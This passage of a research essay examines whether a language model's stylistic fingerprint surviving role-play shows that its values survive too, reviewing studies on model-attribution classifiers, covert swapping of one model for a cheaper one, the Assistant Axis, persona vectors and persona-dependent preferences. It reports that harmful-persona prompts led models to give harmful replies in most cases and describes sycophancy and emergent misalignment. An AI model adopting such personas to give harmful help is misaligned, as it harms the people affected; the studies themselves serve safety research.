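The agents' own choices come closer to a disposition. Agents running on gpt-oss-20b replied to one another's posts 44% more often than random mixing would predict, and replied to GLM-4's posts 32% less often. These preferences kept the same direction when the researchers moved the models to other characters, so at least one tendency to act survived a change of persona. But a preference about which posts to answer has no clear connection with honesty or harm. The general preference for gpt-oss-20b's posts also depended on how the platform worked, since it disappeared when every agent saw the same ranked list of posts.

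### Political personas and a shared role

A political persona can change a model's vocabulary on some subjects and barely affect it on others. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B write encyclopedia articles from memory as a neutral scientific writer, a left-leaning writer and a conservative writer. They counted words from 24 lists chosen for the topics. In articles on Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning writer used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 content words than the conservative writer, who wrote more about development. In articles on the US civil rights movement, the use of progressive vocabulary differed by 4.6 words per 1,000. The political differences disappeared in articles on ancient Babylon.

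A classifier that relied on such words could mistake a change of persona for a change of model. Training it only on Babylon would not reveal this problem, because the personas use the political vocabulary at similar rates there. The word lists concern political framing, however, so a model's scores on all of them could change while its sentence rhythm and punctuation stayed the same.

Saeed and Razniewski also checked the articles' claims against Wikipedia. Among claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, the share it supported differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas of the same model on the same topic. They conclude that the persona changes what an article says but not how often it is right. This kind of accuracy resembles a disposition, and it seems fairly constant here. But nearly all the checkable claims were correct under every persona, which leaves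 little room for a difference to appear. None of the three personas had any reason to get facts wrong, either, so a propagandist or a careless student would be a harder test.

To detect a fingerprint, the similarity between one model's texts under different personas has to be compared with the similarity between different models' texts, because any two English texts share words such as "the", "of" and "and". *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* reports such similarities for political analyses, using cosine similarity, which for these features runs from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). By this measure, the topic matters far more than the author. Two analyses of the same statement by the same model averaged 0.589, while the same model's analyses of different statements averaged only 0.104, barely more than the 0.082 for texts by different models.

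A trained classifier can make use of that small difference. In the same study, four commercial models, and two open-weight ones grouped together as "unknown", analyzed 55 political statements five times each. The author, Juergen Dietrich, fine-tuned a small language model with 220 million parameters to name the source. He scored it with macro F1. For each class, F1 combines precision P, the share of texts assigned to a model that really came from it, with recall R, the share of that model's texts that the classifier found:

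F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes, and 1 is a perfect score. The classifier reached 0.991 on statements that were not in its training set and 0.978 on another 24 new statements.

The impressive score doesn't show that a fingerprint survives a change of role. The political analysis system behind the study normally assigns models to be critical, balanced or charitable advocates, but in this experiment every model received the same system prompt, so the classifier learned to tell models apart within one role. A test across roles would train the classifier on, for example, the critical advocate and try it on the charitable one. The models also wrote at a low temperature, which makes word choice less random and may have made their habits easier to spot.

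The training labels are a smaller problem. For the four commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the labels by guessing the author of each text after seeing some examples. It was right 99.6% of the time, so its errors can't have misled the classifier much. Without examples, Claude was right for about 70% of texts, and Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on a small sample. A system that had learned what to look for could detect the fingerprint, but a capable reader without examples could easily miss it.

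A classifier that identifies a model in one role may also fail to identify it in another. Modarres and colleagues found that their classifiers worked fairly well on prompts from a different source but were much less accurate on tightly constrained writing tasks. A role can impose similar constraints, and a classifier that has learned a model's habits from long, open answers may find few of them in a two-line ruling the model writes as a judge.

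### When one model picks up another's style

A model's style can also change without any instruction to play a character. Tian studied a fraud in which a company resells access to an expensive model but secretly passes the later part of each conversation to a cheaper one. In the experiments, the expensive model wrote the first four replies and a substitute wrote the rest. The user's messages came from a prewritten script, so they couldn't reveal the switch.

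Tian's classifier gives each reply a score for the expensive model, the logit of the probability P that this model wrote it:

logit(P) = log(P / (1 − P)).

Inheriting the conversation raised the substitute's score by 6.52 on average (95% confidence interval 5.93 to 7.11), which multiplies the classifier's odds that the expensive model wrote a reply by about 680. This is a large shift, but it doesn't always make the two models hard to tell apart. Odds of one in a million, for example, would rise only to about one in 1,500.

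The practical effect of the shift therefore depends on the pair of models. Tian set the classifier to flag about 5% of the expensive model's own replies. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stood in for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the classifier caught 97% of its replies in its own conversations but only 72% after a handoff. When Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, stood in for Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. But when DeepSeek stood in for GPT-6.1 Sol, it fell only from 98% to 92%.

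To test whether the substitute was only following the content of the earlier replies, such as their terms or line of argument, Tian had other models paraphrase the first four replies before the substitute read them. If content explained the whole shift, a faithful paraphrase would leave it unchanged, but the shift shrank by 2.73 logits with one paraphrasing model and by 4.33 with another. When the substitute's own paraphrases replaced the earlier replies, the shift shrank by 3.61 logits for substitutes that Tian ran locally.

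Models may respond differently to text they wrote themselves, which could also explain this last result. Tian therefore also had a third model rewrite the history. The substitute's next reply then moved toward the third model's fingerprint by 1.96 logits. Neither the expensive model nor the substitute had written this version, so the substitute wasn't responding to its own text. Human annotators found that between 6% and 18% of the paraphrases had lost important content. With a stricter filter, the effect fell to 1.14 logits.

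Copying whole phrases doesn't explain the effect either. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies also occurred in the earlier conversation, and masking them left the shift unchanged. Formatting explains more of it, especially when the substitute came from the same company. Removing headings, lists and other markup from the history reduced the shift by 63% in those cases, compared with 23% for the local models.

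Telling a model to imitate another model seems to work less well than giving it a conversation to continue, where a few pages of the other model's replies can shift its style without any instruction. In a separate attempt, Tian gave two editing models three sample passages and told them to rewrite replies in the style of those samples. The replies lost their original style without gaining the new one, so Tian dropped the planned experiment. The classifier attributed 38% of one editor's rewrites to the editor itself, so a model told to sound like someone else can keep its own habits.

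Roytburg and Ippolito's prompts combined a description with sample posts that other models may have written, and the classifier still recognized the model. Perhaps the samples, at about 500 characters each, were too short to have much effect, or perhaps a model adapts more to text presented as its own earlier replies. Neither study tested these explanations.

Models also differ in how easily they adapt, so one model's resistance to a borrowed style is weak evidence about another's. When the expensive models continued conversations begun by locally run ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved 3.98 logits toward the other model and GPT-6.1 Sol moved only 0.21. Local models that took over conversations moved between 6.8 and 12.9 logits.

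### A model's habits in a long conversation

A long conversation can change a model's habits even when no other model has taken part. Tian asked models for random digits, a known way to identify them because each model has favorite numbers. Gemma-3-27B chose 3 in 94% of cases at the start of a conversation, but after several turns of its own conversation it chose 7 in 77%. An auditor who had recorded its habits in fresh conversations would have wrongly concluded every time that a different model was answering.

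In the same test, substitutes that had picked up the expensive model's style didn't pick up its habit of choosing certain numbers most often, and the test caught all of them both before and after a handoff. Choosing numbers is trivial behavior, but the result shows that a model can move toward another in style without moving toward it in everything it does.

Tian's remedy was to compare replies given in the same context. At each suspect turn, the auditor sends the whole conversation so far to the genuine expensive model four times, then checks whether the suspect reply looks less like that model's work than the four genuine replies do. After four turns, this method detected 81% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged the genuine model in 5.6% of sessions. A more elaborate version based on embeddings detected every substitute.

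So even a model that has taken on some of another's style can still be distinguished from it, as long as the two are compared in the same context. Similarly, the rates of the two invented models both fell from the pirate persona to the villain persona, but the gap between them stayed the same.

For the models and characters tested so far, the premise that the fingerprint persists across personas holds in the sense that a trained classifier can usually identify which of several known models wrote a character's lines. The stronger claim that each model keeps a fixed style in every context is false for the models Tian tested.

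This limits what the argument could establish about values, even if style and values did behave alike. The equivalent of an identifiable style would be an identifiable difference in conduct. Model A might always be a little less willing than model B to leave the sailor behind, whether both play the villain or both play the judge. That would help someone choose between the two models for a given role, but it wouldn't show that A's villain is as safe as A's judge, which an auditor who tested only the judge would need to know.

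## Whether style and disposition have a common source in training

Premise 3 is that the fingerprint and the dispositions have a common source in training. This could mean that both come from the same stage of training, the same training examples, or the same mechanism inside the finished network. Suppose developers post-train a network on cooking answers full of headings and on plain-prose refusals to explain poisons. The headings and the refusals then come from the same stage but from different examples. If the refusals also had headings, the same examples would teach both, but the network might still produce them through separate mechanisms.

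The inference from style to values requires that both depend on a shared mechanism. A persona prompt changes only the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the network processes a text. If headings and refusals depend on different activations, a prompt can stop the refusals without removing the headings, even if every training example contained both.

### One reward for a whole reply

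The general case for premise 3 starts from how post-training works. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to reproduce sample replies. For a prompt x and a sample reply y, the training procedure lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Each token of the reply adds one term to this sum, whether the token expresses a decision or only a tone. Training on a sample refusal that opens with "I'm sorry" therefore teaches the model to apologize as well as to refuse.

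In reinforcement learning, the network writes its own replies and a scoring system gives each one a reward R. In the simplest version, the weights move in proportion to

R(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would make a token more likely. One reward multiplies the whole sum. If a rater prefers a reply because it is honest, the update also makes its bullet points more likely.

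Averaging over many replies weakens this argument. Suppose that a reply earns a reward of 1 for refusing to explain a poison and 0 for explaining it, and that warm replies refuse exactly as often as curt ones. The updates toward warmth and toward curtness then cancel out on average, and the network learns to refuse without learning a tone. Reinforcement learning links tone to conduct only if the two occur together in the replies that earn rewards, or if raters also reward the tone. With a limited number of replies, some chance correlations will remain and can leave the network with a stylistic habit that no rater wanted.

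### The fingerprint before and after post-training

Networks clearly have fingerprints before post-training, which suggests that the fingerprint doesn't come mainly from that stage. Sun and colleagues, whose classifier distinguished five commercial models, also tested four families of open-weight networks: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The classifier identified the right family for 87.3% of texts from the base versions, which have only had pre-training, and 96.3% from the post-trained versions. Guessing would give 25%. For five of the six pairs of base networks, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time. The figures for base and post-trained networks aren't strictly comparable, because the post-trained networks answered dialogue prompts while the base networks continued web pages.

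Post-training changes which features identify a network. When Sun and colleagues kept only the formatting marks and replaced all the other text with a placeholder, they identified post-trained networks with 77.7% accuracy and base networks with 38.5%. They could also tell the post-trained version of one Qwen network from its own base version 96.8% of the time. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which compared networks' writing with human texts in English and Czech, also reports that base networks often imitated human style better than post-trained ones, though this varied by language.

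Much of what makes a post-trained network's style identifiable comes from the replies it learned from. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5% (guessing would give 50%). They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base network, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's. The classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

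Those replies also contain decisions about what to help with, so they could have shaped the copies' dispositions as well. But Sun and colleagues measured only whether a classifier could identify the texts. Their result shows that style depends on the examples, not that the same examples teach dispositions. A network could learn its style from every dialogue in the set and its caution from the few that contain a refusal.

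### A fingerprint from a random seed

Some causes of a model's fingerprint contain nothing that could teach it a value. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* trained several small networks on the same 100 billion tokens of web text and varied one setting at a time, including the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), weight decay (which pulls the weights toward zero), and the random seed (which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data). It then tested whether a classifier could identify which network wrote each text.

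| What differed between the networks | Classifier correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and everything else (six public networks) | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Number of parameters | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Learning rate | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Random seed | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Weight decay | 43.0% | 33.3% |
| Starting weights only | 39.9% | 33.3% |

A random seed leaves a detectable trace in a model's writing, even though it contains no instruction about honesty or harm. Data order had a similar effect on a small scale in fine-tuning. When three copies of one network were trained on the same instruction data in different orders, the classifier identified which copy had written a text 40.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

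A defender of premise 3 could answer that the seed may affect dispositions too. The study does not rule this out, because it measured the networks' texts and their scores on reasoning tests but not their dispositions. But even if the seed affected both, it would match styles with dispositions by chance. A seed that made a network use one word more often could make it either more or less willing to lie. Their shared dependence on the seed would therefore give no reason to expect a network's style and dispositions to persist together.

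The effect of the seed is also small. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored about 19 when only the seed differed and 82 on the six public networks. When the researchers continued training to a trillion tokens, networks that differed only in data order or starting weights became harder to tell apart. The fingerprints of commercial models probably come more from their training data than from the seed.

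But training data can make a model's writing recognizable without conveying any values. One of the strongest signs that text came from the Japanese model Sarashina2 was the string "XXXX", which often replaces a telephone number or email address on web pages. For Mistral, the strongest signs included the symbols that mark a heading. The researchers think such features reflect how each developer selected and cleaned its data. Masking telephone numbers in that data has no obvious connection to whether the trained model would deceive anyone.

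*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) proposes a cause that operates while the network writes. People mostly ask chat systems for explanations, and explanatory documents contain more headings and lists than the average training text. A network that has learned this will produce many headings, and any pattern already in its reply makes more of the same likely. Semicolons become rarer because they are more common in narrative. This account requires neither a reward for headings nor any attitude toward the reader. It also implies that part of the style should change when a character tells a story instead of explaining something. Because people ask all chat models for similar things, the proposal explains the style they share better than it explains how they differ.

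### The Assistant Axis

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from models' internal activations. At each token, a layer's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular way for the numbers to change together. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

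They began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts for each role, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another language model judged how fully each reply played the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't play it at all. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role, and did the same for replies in which the model spoke as its usual self. The Assistant Axis is the difference

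v = h̄(Assistant) − h̄(roles),

where h̄(Assistant) is the average activation for the default Assistant and h̄(roles) is the average of the vectors for fully played roles.

The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, without labelling which character was the Assistant. In all three models, roles such as consultant and reviewer were near one end of this direction, along with the default Assistant, and bards, ghosts or tricksters were near the other. At each model's middle layer, the cosine similarity between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The characters in these models therefore seem to differ internally mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

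Lu and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of v to the activations at every token. Without steering, Qwen in the role of a debugger still gave its name as Qwen. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to a god of code. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

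Steering models along the axis toward the Assistant also reduced harmful replies significantly. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a persona likely to go along with a harmful request. Without steering, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the replies were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the same kinds of questions without a persona. With steering, the models usually kept answering but changed their advice. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist, it recommended property damage and cyberattacks without steering, and boycotts with it.

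A gentler method, activation capping, changes the activations h only when they move too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula raises any position below τ to τ and leaves the others unchanged. Capping several layers at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and other skills.

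A single direction thus influences who the model claims to be, how it talks and whether it helps with harmful requests. In long simulated conversations, users who asked for a specific authorial voice, such as rougher and more ironic writing, tended to move the model away from the Assistant end of the axis. We would expect this if premise 3 is true and "common source" means a shared mechanism.

### Why this mechanism doesn't support the inference

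For a persistent fingerprint to reveal persistent dispositions, a shared mechanism has to meet two conditions. If m is the internal state that the style and the dispositions share, the fingerprint must not be able to stay the same when m changes. Otherwise, its persistence wouldn't show that m had persisted. The dispositions must also not be able to change while m stays the same. The reasoning would then run

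fingerprint persists → m persists → dispositions persist.

The position along the Assistant Axis seems to fail both conditions. A role prompt can move the model along the axis, which is defined as the difference between the Assistant and played roles. Yet Roytburg and Ippolito's classifier still recognized models that were playing characters it had never seen. One of these models was Qwen3-32B, which Lu and colleagues also studied. A recognizable fingerprint can therefore probably survive a change in m. The two experiments match only loosely, because Roytburg and Ippolito's characters were all AI agents and may have stayed fairly close to the Assistant. Neither team measured both the fingerprint and the position on the axis in the same texts.

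The second condition fails more clearly. Lu and colleagues had Qwen adopt each of the 275 roles and answer a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, so position could account for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave harmful replies more often, so an auditor who knew only the position along the axis couldn't tell them apart.

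More of the variation that could encode style may also lie outside the axis than along it. On ordinary chat replies, all the directions that distinguish characters together accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns content and syntax. A preference for one sentence pattern could persist in that remaining variation while the character, and its willingness to do harm, changes.

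A smaller doubt is whether a model has only one representation of the Assistant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared Assistant Axes across languages and found a cosine similarity of 0.62 between the Chinese and English axes, lower than between English and any other language with plentiful training data. One explanation it offers is that the Chinese Assistant has learned rules about politically sensitive topics that the English Assistant lacks. If so, the default Assistant could have the same manner in every language but different dispositions.

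The Assistant Axis also complicates the claim that the Assistant's conduct comes from post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of two models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and used it to steer the base versions. When steered toward the Assistant, the base models completed openings such as "My job is to" with more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits from helpful human characters learned in pre-training. Post-training later added other associations, such as being an AI. Neither the fingerprint nor the Assistant's helpfulness comes entirely from one stage of training.

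### Separate directions for manner and conduct

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a similar method for individual traits. Given a trait's name and description, an automated procedure writes prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that suppress it. The persona vector is the average activation for replies that show the trait minus the average for replies that don't. The researchers concentrated on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), and also experimented with politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. When they steered Qwen 2.5 7B with the "evil" vector, it talked about unethical acts, and with the "sycophancy" vector, it flattered the user.

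The list mixes traits of conduct, such as evil, with traits of manner, such as politeness. That researchers can extract a vector for each suggests that a network might change one without the other, but the vectors may overlap. Adding α times a vector u changes the position along another vector v of length 1 by

α · ⟨u, v⟩.

If the directions for politeness and evil are perpendicular, their cosine similarity is zero. If it were −0.6, every step toward politeness would also be 0.6 of a step away from evil. Anthropic's account doesn't report how much the two directions overlap. A direct test would be to steer a network toward politeness and count its harmful replies, then steer it toward evil and check whether its politeness and stylistic fingerprint changed.

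Anthropic's training experiments bear on whether the same examples have to produce the same dispositions. In one, a network fine-tuned on wrong answers to math problems also became more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination, a case of emergent misalignment. In another, researchers added the vector for the unwanted trait to the network's activations during fine-tuning. The training then no longer had to change the network's own character to fit the examples, and the network largely kept its good behavior after they stopped adding the vector. Its score on a standard knowledge test barely fell.

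So the same examples may or may not give a network an unwanted disposition, depending on what else the developers do during training. The published summary doesn't cover whether the protected network still picked up the wording of the mistaken answers. If the network did, the examples would have passed on a style without the disposition that normally comes with it.

Anthropic also found that developers can estimate in advance which examples will teach a trait. Models trained on real conversations that strongly activated the sycophancy vector became the most sycophantic. Dispositions therefore depend on the choice of examples, as style does in Sun and colleagues' experiments. This gives some support for a common source in the second sense, but neither study measured both the style and the disposition that a single set of examples produced.

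### What a role-played character keeps from the Assistant

A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed picture than a single axis. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and b is a constant. For any token, most of the fᵢ are zero. Researchers interpret a feature by checking when it is active and by steering with it.

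*Many Are My Names* (2026) applied this method to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and checked the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. The models spoke as the Assistant, role-played four personas and wrote stories. Increasing some features made a character more like the Assistant. For example, the character might start asking whether it could help, or describe itself as a language model. In Gemma, these features were active on average in 83% of samples from the Assistant, 51% from role-played personas and 2% from stories.

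Unlike a character in a story, a role-played persona therefore seems to be partly an altered version of the Assistant. The overlap is largest in the earliest of the three layers examined and shrinks in the later ones, where the personas' own features appear.

| Features in Gemma | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by the Assistant and all four personas | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| Setting a tone, such as formal or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
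| Adding a subject, such as teaching or animals | 2 | 24 | 42 |

This is some of the best evidence for persona leakage, and it gives a defender of persistent values a better candidate for m than the Assistant Axis. If the shared features controlled both the fingerprint and the refusals, both could persist during role-play. But the shared core, as far as the study identifies it, is mostly a tendency to offer help, reassure the user or mention being an AI. The study does not establish that the core contains the fingerprint or an aversion to harm.

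The researchers found no feature for the Assistant's way of speaking. Its plain style seems to appear when certain features for vivid narration are inactive. One of these features was active in about 4% of Assistant samples, but in at least 97.5% of samples from stories and from three of the four personas. It was active in 45% of samples from the fourth persona, a teacher who writes much like the Assistant.

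Changing that feature can change a character's manner without changing who the character is. When Gemma played an elven archivist called Lyra, she adjusted her spectacles and smoothed her velvet robe before greeting the user. With the feature suppressed, she was still the archivist but talked like the Assistant, beginning "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra".

The opposite combination occurred in Llama. In a pilot experiment, Llama held ten-turn emotional conversations with another model and gradually moved from ordinary advice to immersive role-play. In three of these conversations, it kept repeating safety refusals even though the feature for vivid narration was active. Three conversations with a small model are weak evidence, but they show that at least one disposition can outlast the Assistant's usual style.

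Comparing role-play with fiction could also test where the fingerprint comes from. If it depends on the Assistant's shared features, a classifier should be less accurate at recognizing a network from a villain in a story than from the same villain in a role-play conversation. If accuracy is the same for both, the fingerprint probably comes from elsewhere in the network.

### A style the network can't change on request

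A model's stylistic fingerprint might persist because the network can't write any other way. Similarly, a clerk who copies out a will and a ransom note leaves the same handwriting on both, because few people can disguise their handwriting for a whole page. The handwriting identifies the clerk, but it isn't evidence that the clerk would kidnap anyone. If a model's dispositions are easy to change on request and its fingerprint is hard to change, the persistence of the fingerprint is little evidence that the dispositions persist too. This can be called the controllability objection.

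Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well language models can imitate a person's writing style. They collected texts by 400 ordinary authors. They gave each model five samples by one author and a summary of another text by the same author, and asked it to write that text in the author's style. A program trained to judge whether two texts have the same author then compared the result with the original. The program was right about nine times in ten on human texts. The table gives the range, across models, of the share of imitations it judged to be by the original author.

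| Type of text | Five samples and a summary | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The models' imitations of journalists often passed, and did so almost as often when the models had seen none of the journalist's work. Most of that success must therefore come from the content and the conventions of news writing. On blogs, where personal style varies more, about four in five imitations failed even with samples. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made very little difference. A commercial detector classed fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's imitations of news, Reddit posts and blogs as human writing, although Wang and colleagues warn that the detector may be better at spotting text from GPT models than from others.

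Dispositions changed much more easily in Lu and colleagues' experiments, where persona prompts a few sentences long made most replies from normally cautious models harmful. In the style study, several pages of examples often couldn't make a model write like a particular blogger. The two studies used different models, but the contrast is what the controllability objection predicts.

The objection doesn't apply to every feature of style. Sun and colleagues asked models to answer in plain text without lists, bold type or other formatting. The models could do so, but the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%, so the prompt controlled the formatting and left most of the rest of the fingerprint intact. A prompt can't change every disposition either. Between 11% and 35% of the replies to Lu and colleagues' harmful personas were still harmless, so the personas didn't always overcome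 whatever makes these models cautious.

It is also uncertain whether the models in *Catch Me If You Can?* were unable to write differently or had only learned not to. Wang and colleagues prompted the models without fine-tuning them, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Base networks often imitate human style better than post-trained ones, which suggests that some of the ability exists before post-training and that post-training makes it harder to use. A style that persists for that reason is closer to a disposition than handwriting is, because the network could have written differently.

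The most informative features of style would therefore be those that a model can drop when asked but keeps when playing a character. If a model can write without headings but still uses them when playing a pirate, inability doesn't explain the headings. Something from the Assistant has probably carried over into the pirate, which makes it more reasonable to ask whether the Assistant's caution has too. A classifier trained to get the highest accuracy isn't trained to favor such features, and will use whatever distinguishes the models best, including habits that none of them can change.

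## Whether values and preferences persist when measured directly

Researchers can test whether the Assistant's caution carries over to the other characters a model plays, rather than infer it from the model's style. They can give the model many personas and ask each one what it values, let each one choose between tasks, or check which replies it is likely to write. The methods give different results. When models play ordinary people, their questionnaire answers about harm and fairness vary little from one person to the next, but a one-paragraph persona can greatly change their preferences when they choose between tasks.

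### Two hundred random people

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) made an early case for persistence in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*. They tested seven models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, all of which now have successors. Each model answered two questionnaires, playing 200 people for each. A program picked each person's age, sex, income, job, religion and other attributes at random, which produced some odd combinations, such as a farm manager with the highest possible income and only an early childhood education. Speaking as each person, the models rated statements on a six-point scale from "Not at all like me" to "Very much like me".

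To measure how much the answers varied, Lee and colleagues used an index based on entropy:

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i. I is 0 if the answers are spread evenly over all six options, 0.61 if they are split evenly between two, and 1 if they all go to one. The researchers also compared each model's answers with and without a persona using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and increases as they diverge. The table gives averages over the seven models.

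| Moral dimension | Index I | Divergence from answers without a persona | Answers in the top two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.499 | 0.288 | 91% |
| Harm | 0.460 | 0.285 | 89% |
| Loyalty to one's group | 0.201 | 0.470 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.186 | 0.476 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.166 | 0.432 | 62% |

The models' answers were spread over the equivalent of about two and a half of the six options on fairness, compared with four and a half on purity. In three models that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, the average score for tradition rose from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones. Religion had an effect of 1.42 standard deviations on tradition, but only 0.32 on universalism, the value closest to harm avoidance and fairness. They suggest that training fixes the values developers care most about and leaves others open to influence from the persona.

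But there was little reason to expect these personas to change the models' answers about harm. One of the statements is that hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst things a person could do. Most people would presumably agree, whatever their job, marital status or religion. So a model that portrayed 200 real people perfectly might also give nearly constant answers, and the study had no human sample for comparison. It also didn't include personas designed to bring out harmful behavior, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

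The researchers repeated the test with new sets of 200 personas and found correlations of about 0.99 between the sets. They conclude that the bias comes from the models rather than the choice of personas. Because each set contained different personas, the correlations presumably compare averages. Averages over 200 random personas would agree closely even if the individual personas disagreed, just as two large polls of the same country give similar results.

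Putting the questions in random order had a larger effect, even though it didn't change their moral content. Lee and colleagues did this for 60 personas and measured each moral dimension relative to the average rating. Harm fell from 0.60 to 0.14 and authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08, shrinking the gap between them by about four fifths. Harm still ranked above authority, and the scores before and after the change correlated at 0.77.

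More recent models don't all start from the same values. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how models without a persona scored on the moral questionnaire, which normally runs from 0 to 5. DeepSeek V3 scored 4.57 for harm and 3.20 for authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.00 for both, and 2.50 for purity. Read literally, Sonnet's scores would mean that it cares less about harm than about purity, which doesn't fit its behavior in other tests.

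### A coin toss in the user's voice

In the coin-toss test by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's words, including the result of the toss, and the coin nearly always landed on the side that led to the harmless task. To check that the model didn't just favor the word "heads", they paired each of five tasks that Sonnet likes with each of five that it dislikes, and assigned every pair to heads and tails both ways, which made 50 versions. Across these versions, Sonnet still gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome it preferred, but its base model did not.

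Persona leakage could explain this result, but so could the network's own preferences or a habit of writing stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. A story about a villain could help separate these explanations. Suppose the villain tosses a coin to decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and later chooses freely between two similar tasks. If the network only arranges events to suit the Assistant, the coin should land on the harmless task more often, but the villain can still choose the harmful one. If the Assistant's traits leak into every character, the villain should choose the harmful task less often than in the base network's version of the story. The published test can't show how strong any leakage is, because the user in it doesn't say which outcome he wants, and even slight leakage could determine the result when nothing in the character opposes it.

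Marks and colleagues also gave Sonnet the beginning of a document with instructions for making anthrax. The text wasn't a dialogue and didn't involve the Assistant, but Sonnet always changed the subject immediately. They report that post-trained models strongly resist writing certain extremely harmful content in any format. This resistance persists when the model isn't writing as the Assistant, but it may not come from a value that its characters share. Marks and colleagues describe how a network trained never to produce sexual content could behave as if all its text passed through a filter, without any character objecting to the content. A similar filter might stop a villain from giving out an anthrax recipe, but that would be no reason to expect him to be honest.

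Most of what post-trained models write outside dialogues shows little sign of the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, adding technical details about the Python version instead of writing a poem. In their experience, such continuations look very similar to those of networks that have only been pre-trained, so the coin toss and the anthrax document are exceptions.

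### One preference direction for opposing preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured what models choose instead of asking what they value. They showed a model two tasks at a time and recorded which one it chose to complete. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that represents how much the model favors it. In the Thurstonian model that they used, each task i has an average appeal μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and

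Pr(i chosen over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have the same average appeal, the model chooses each of them half the time. The larger the gap, the more reliably it chooses the favorite.

Gemma-3-27B made these choices as the Assistant and as six other characters: a mathematician, a slacker, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. Adding the line "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed the Assistant's preferences, which correlated at 0.975 with those it had without a prompt. The six characters' utilities had correlations with the Assistant's ranging from about −0.15 to 0.45.

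By this measure, preferences change a lot with the persona. But the researchers deliberately chose characters with different preferences, and most of the prompts described the tasks the character would like or hate. Less explicit personas might have preferences closer to the Assistant's. Of the fifteen personas in the initial pool, only Kross had utilities that correlated negatively with the Assistant's.

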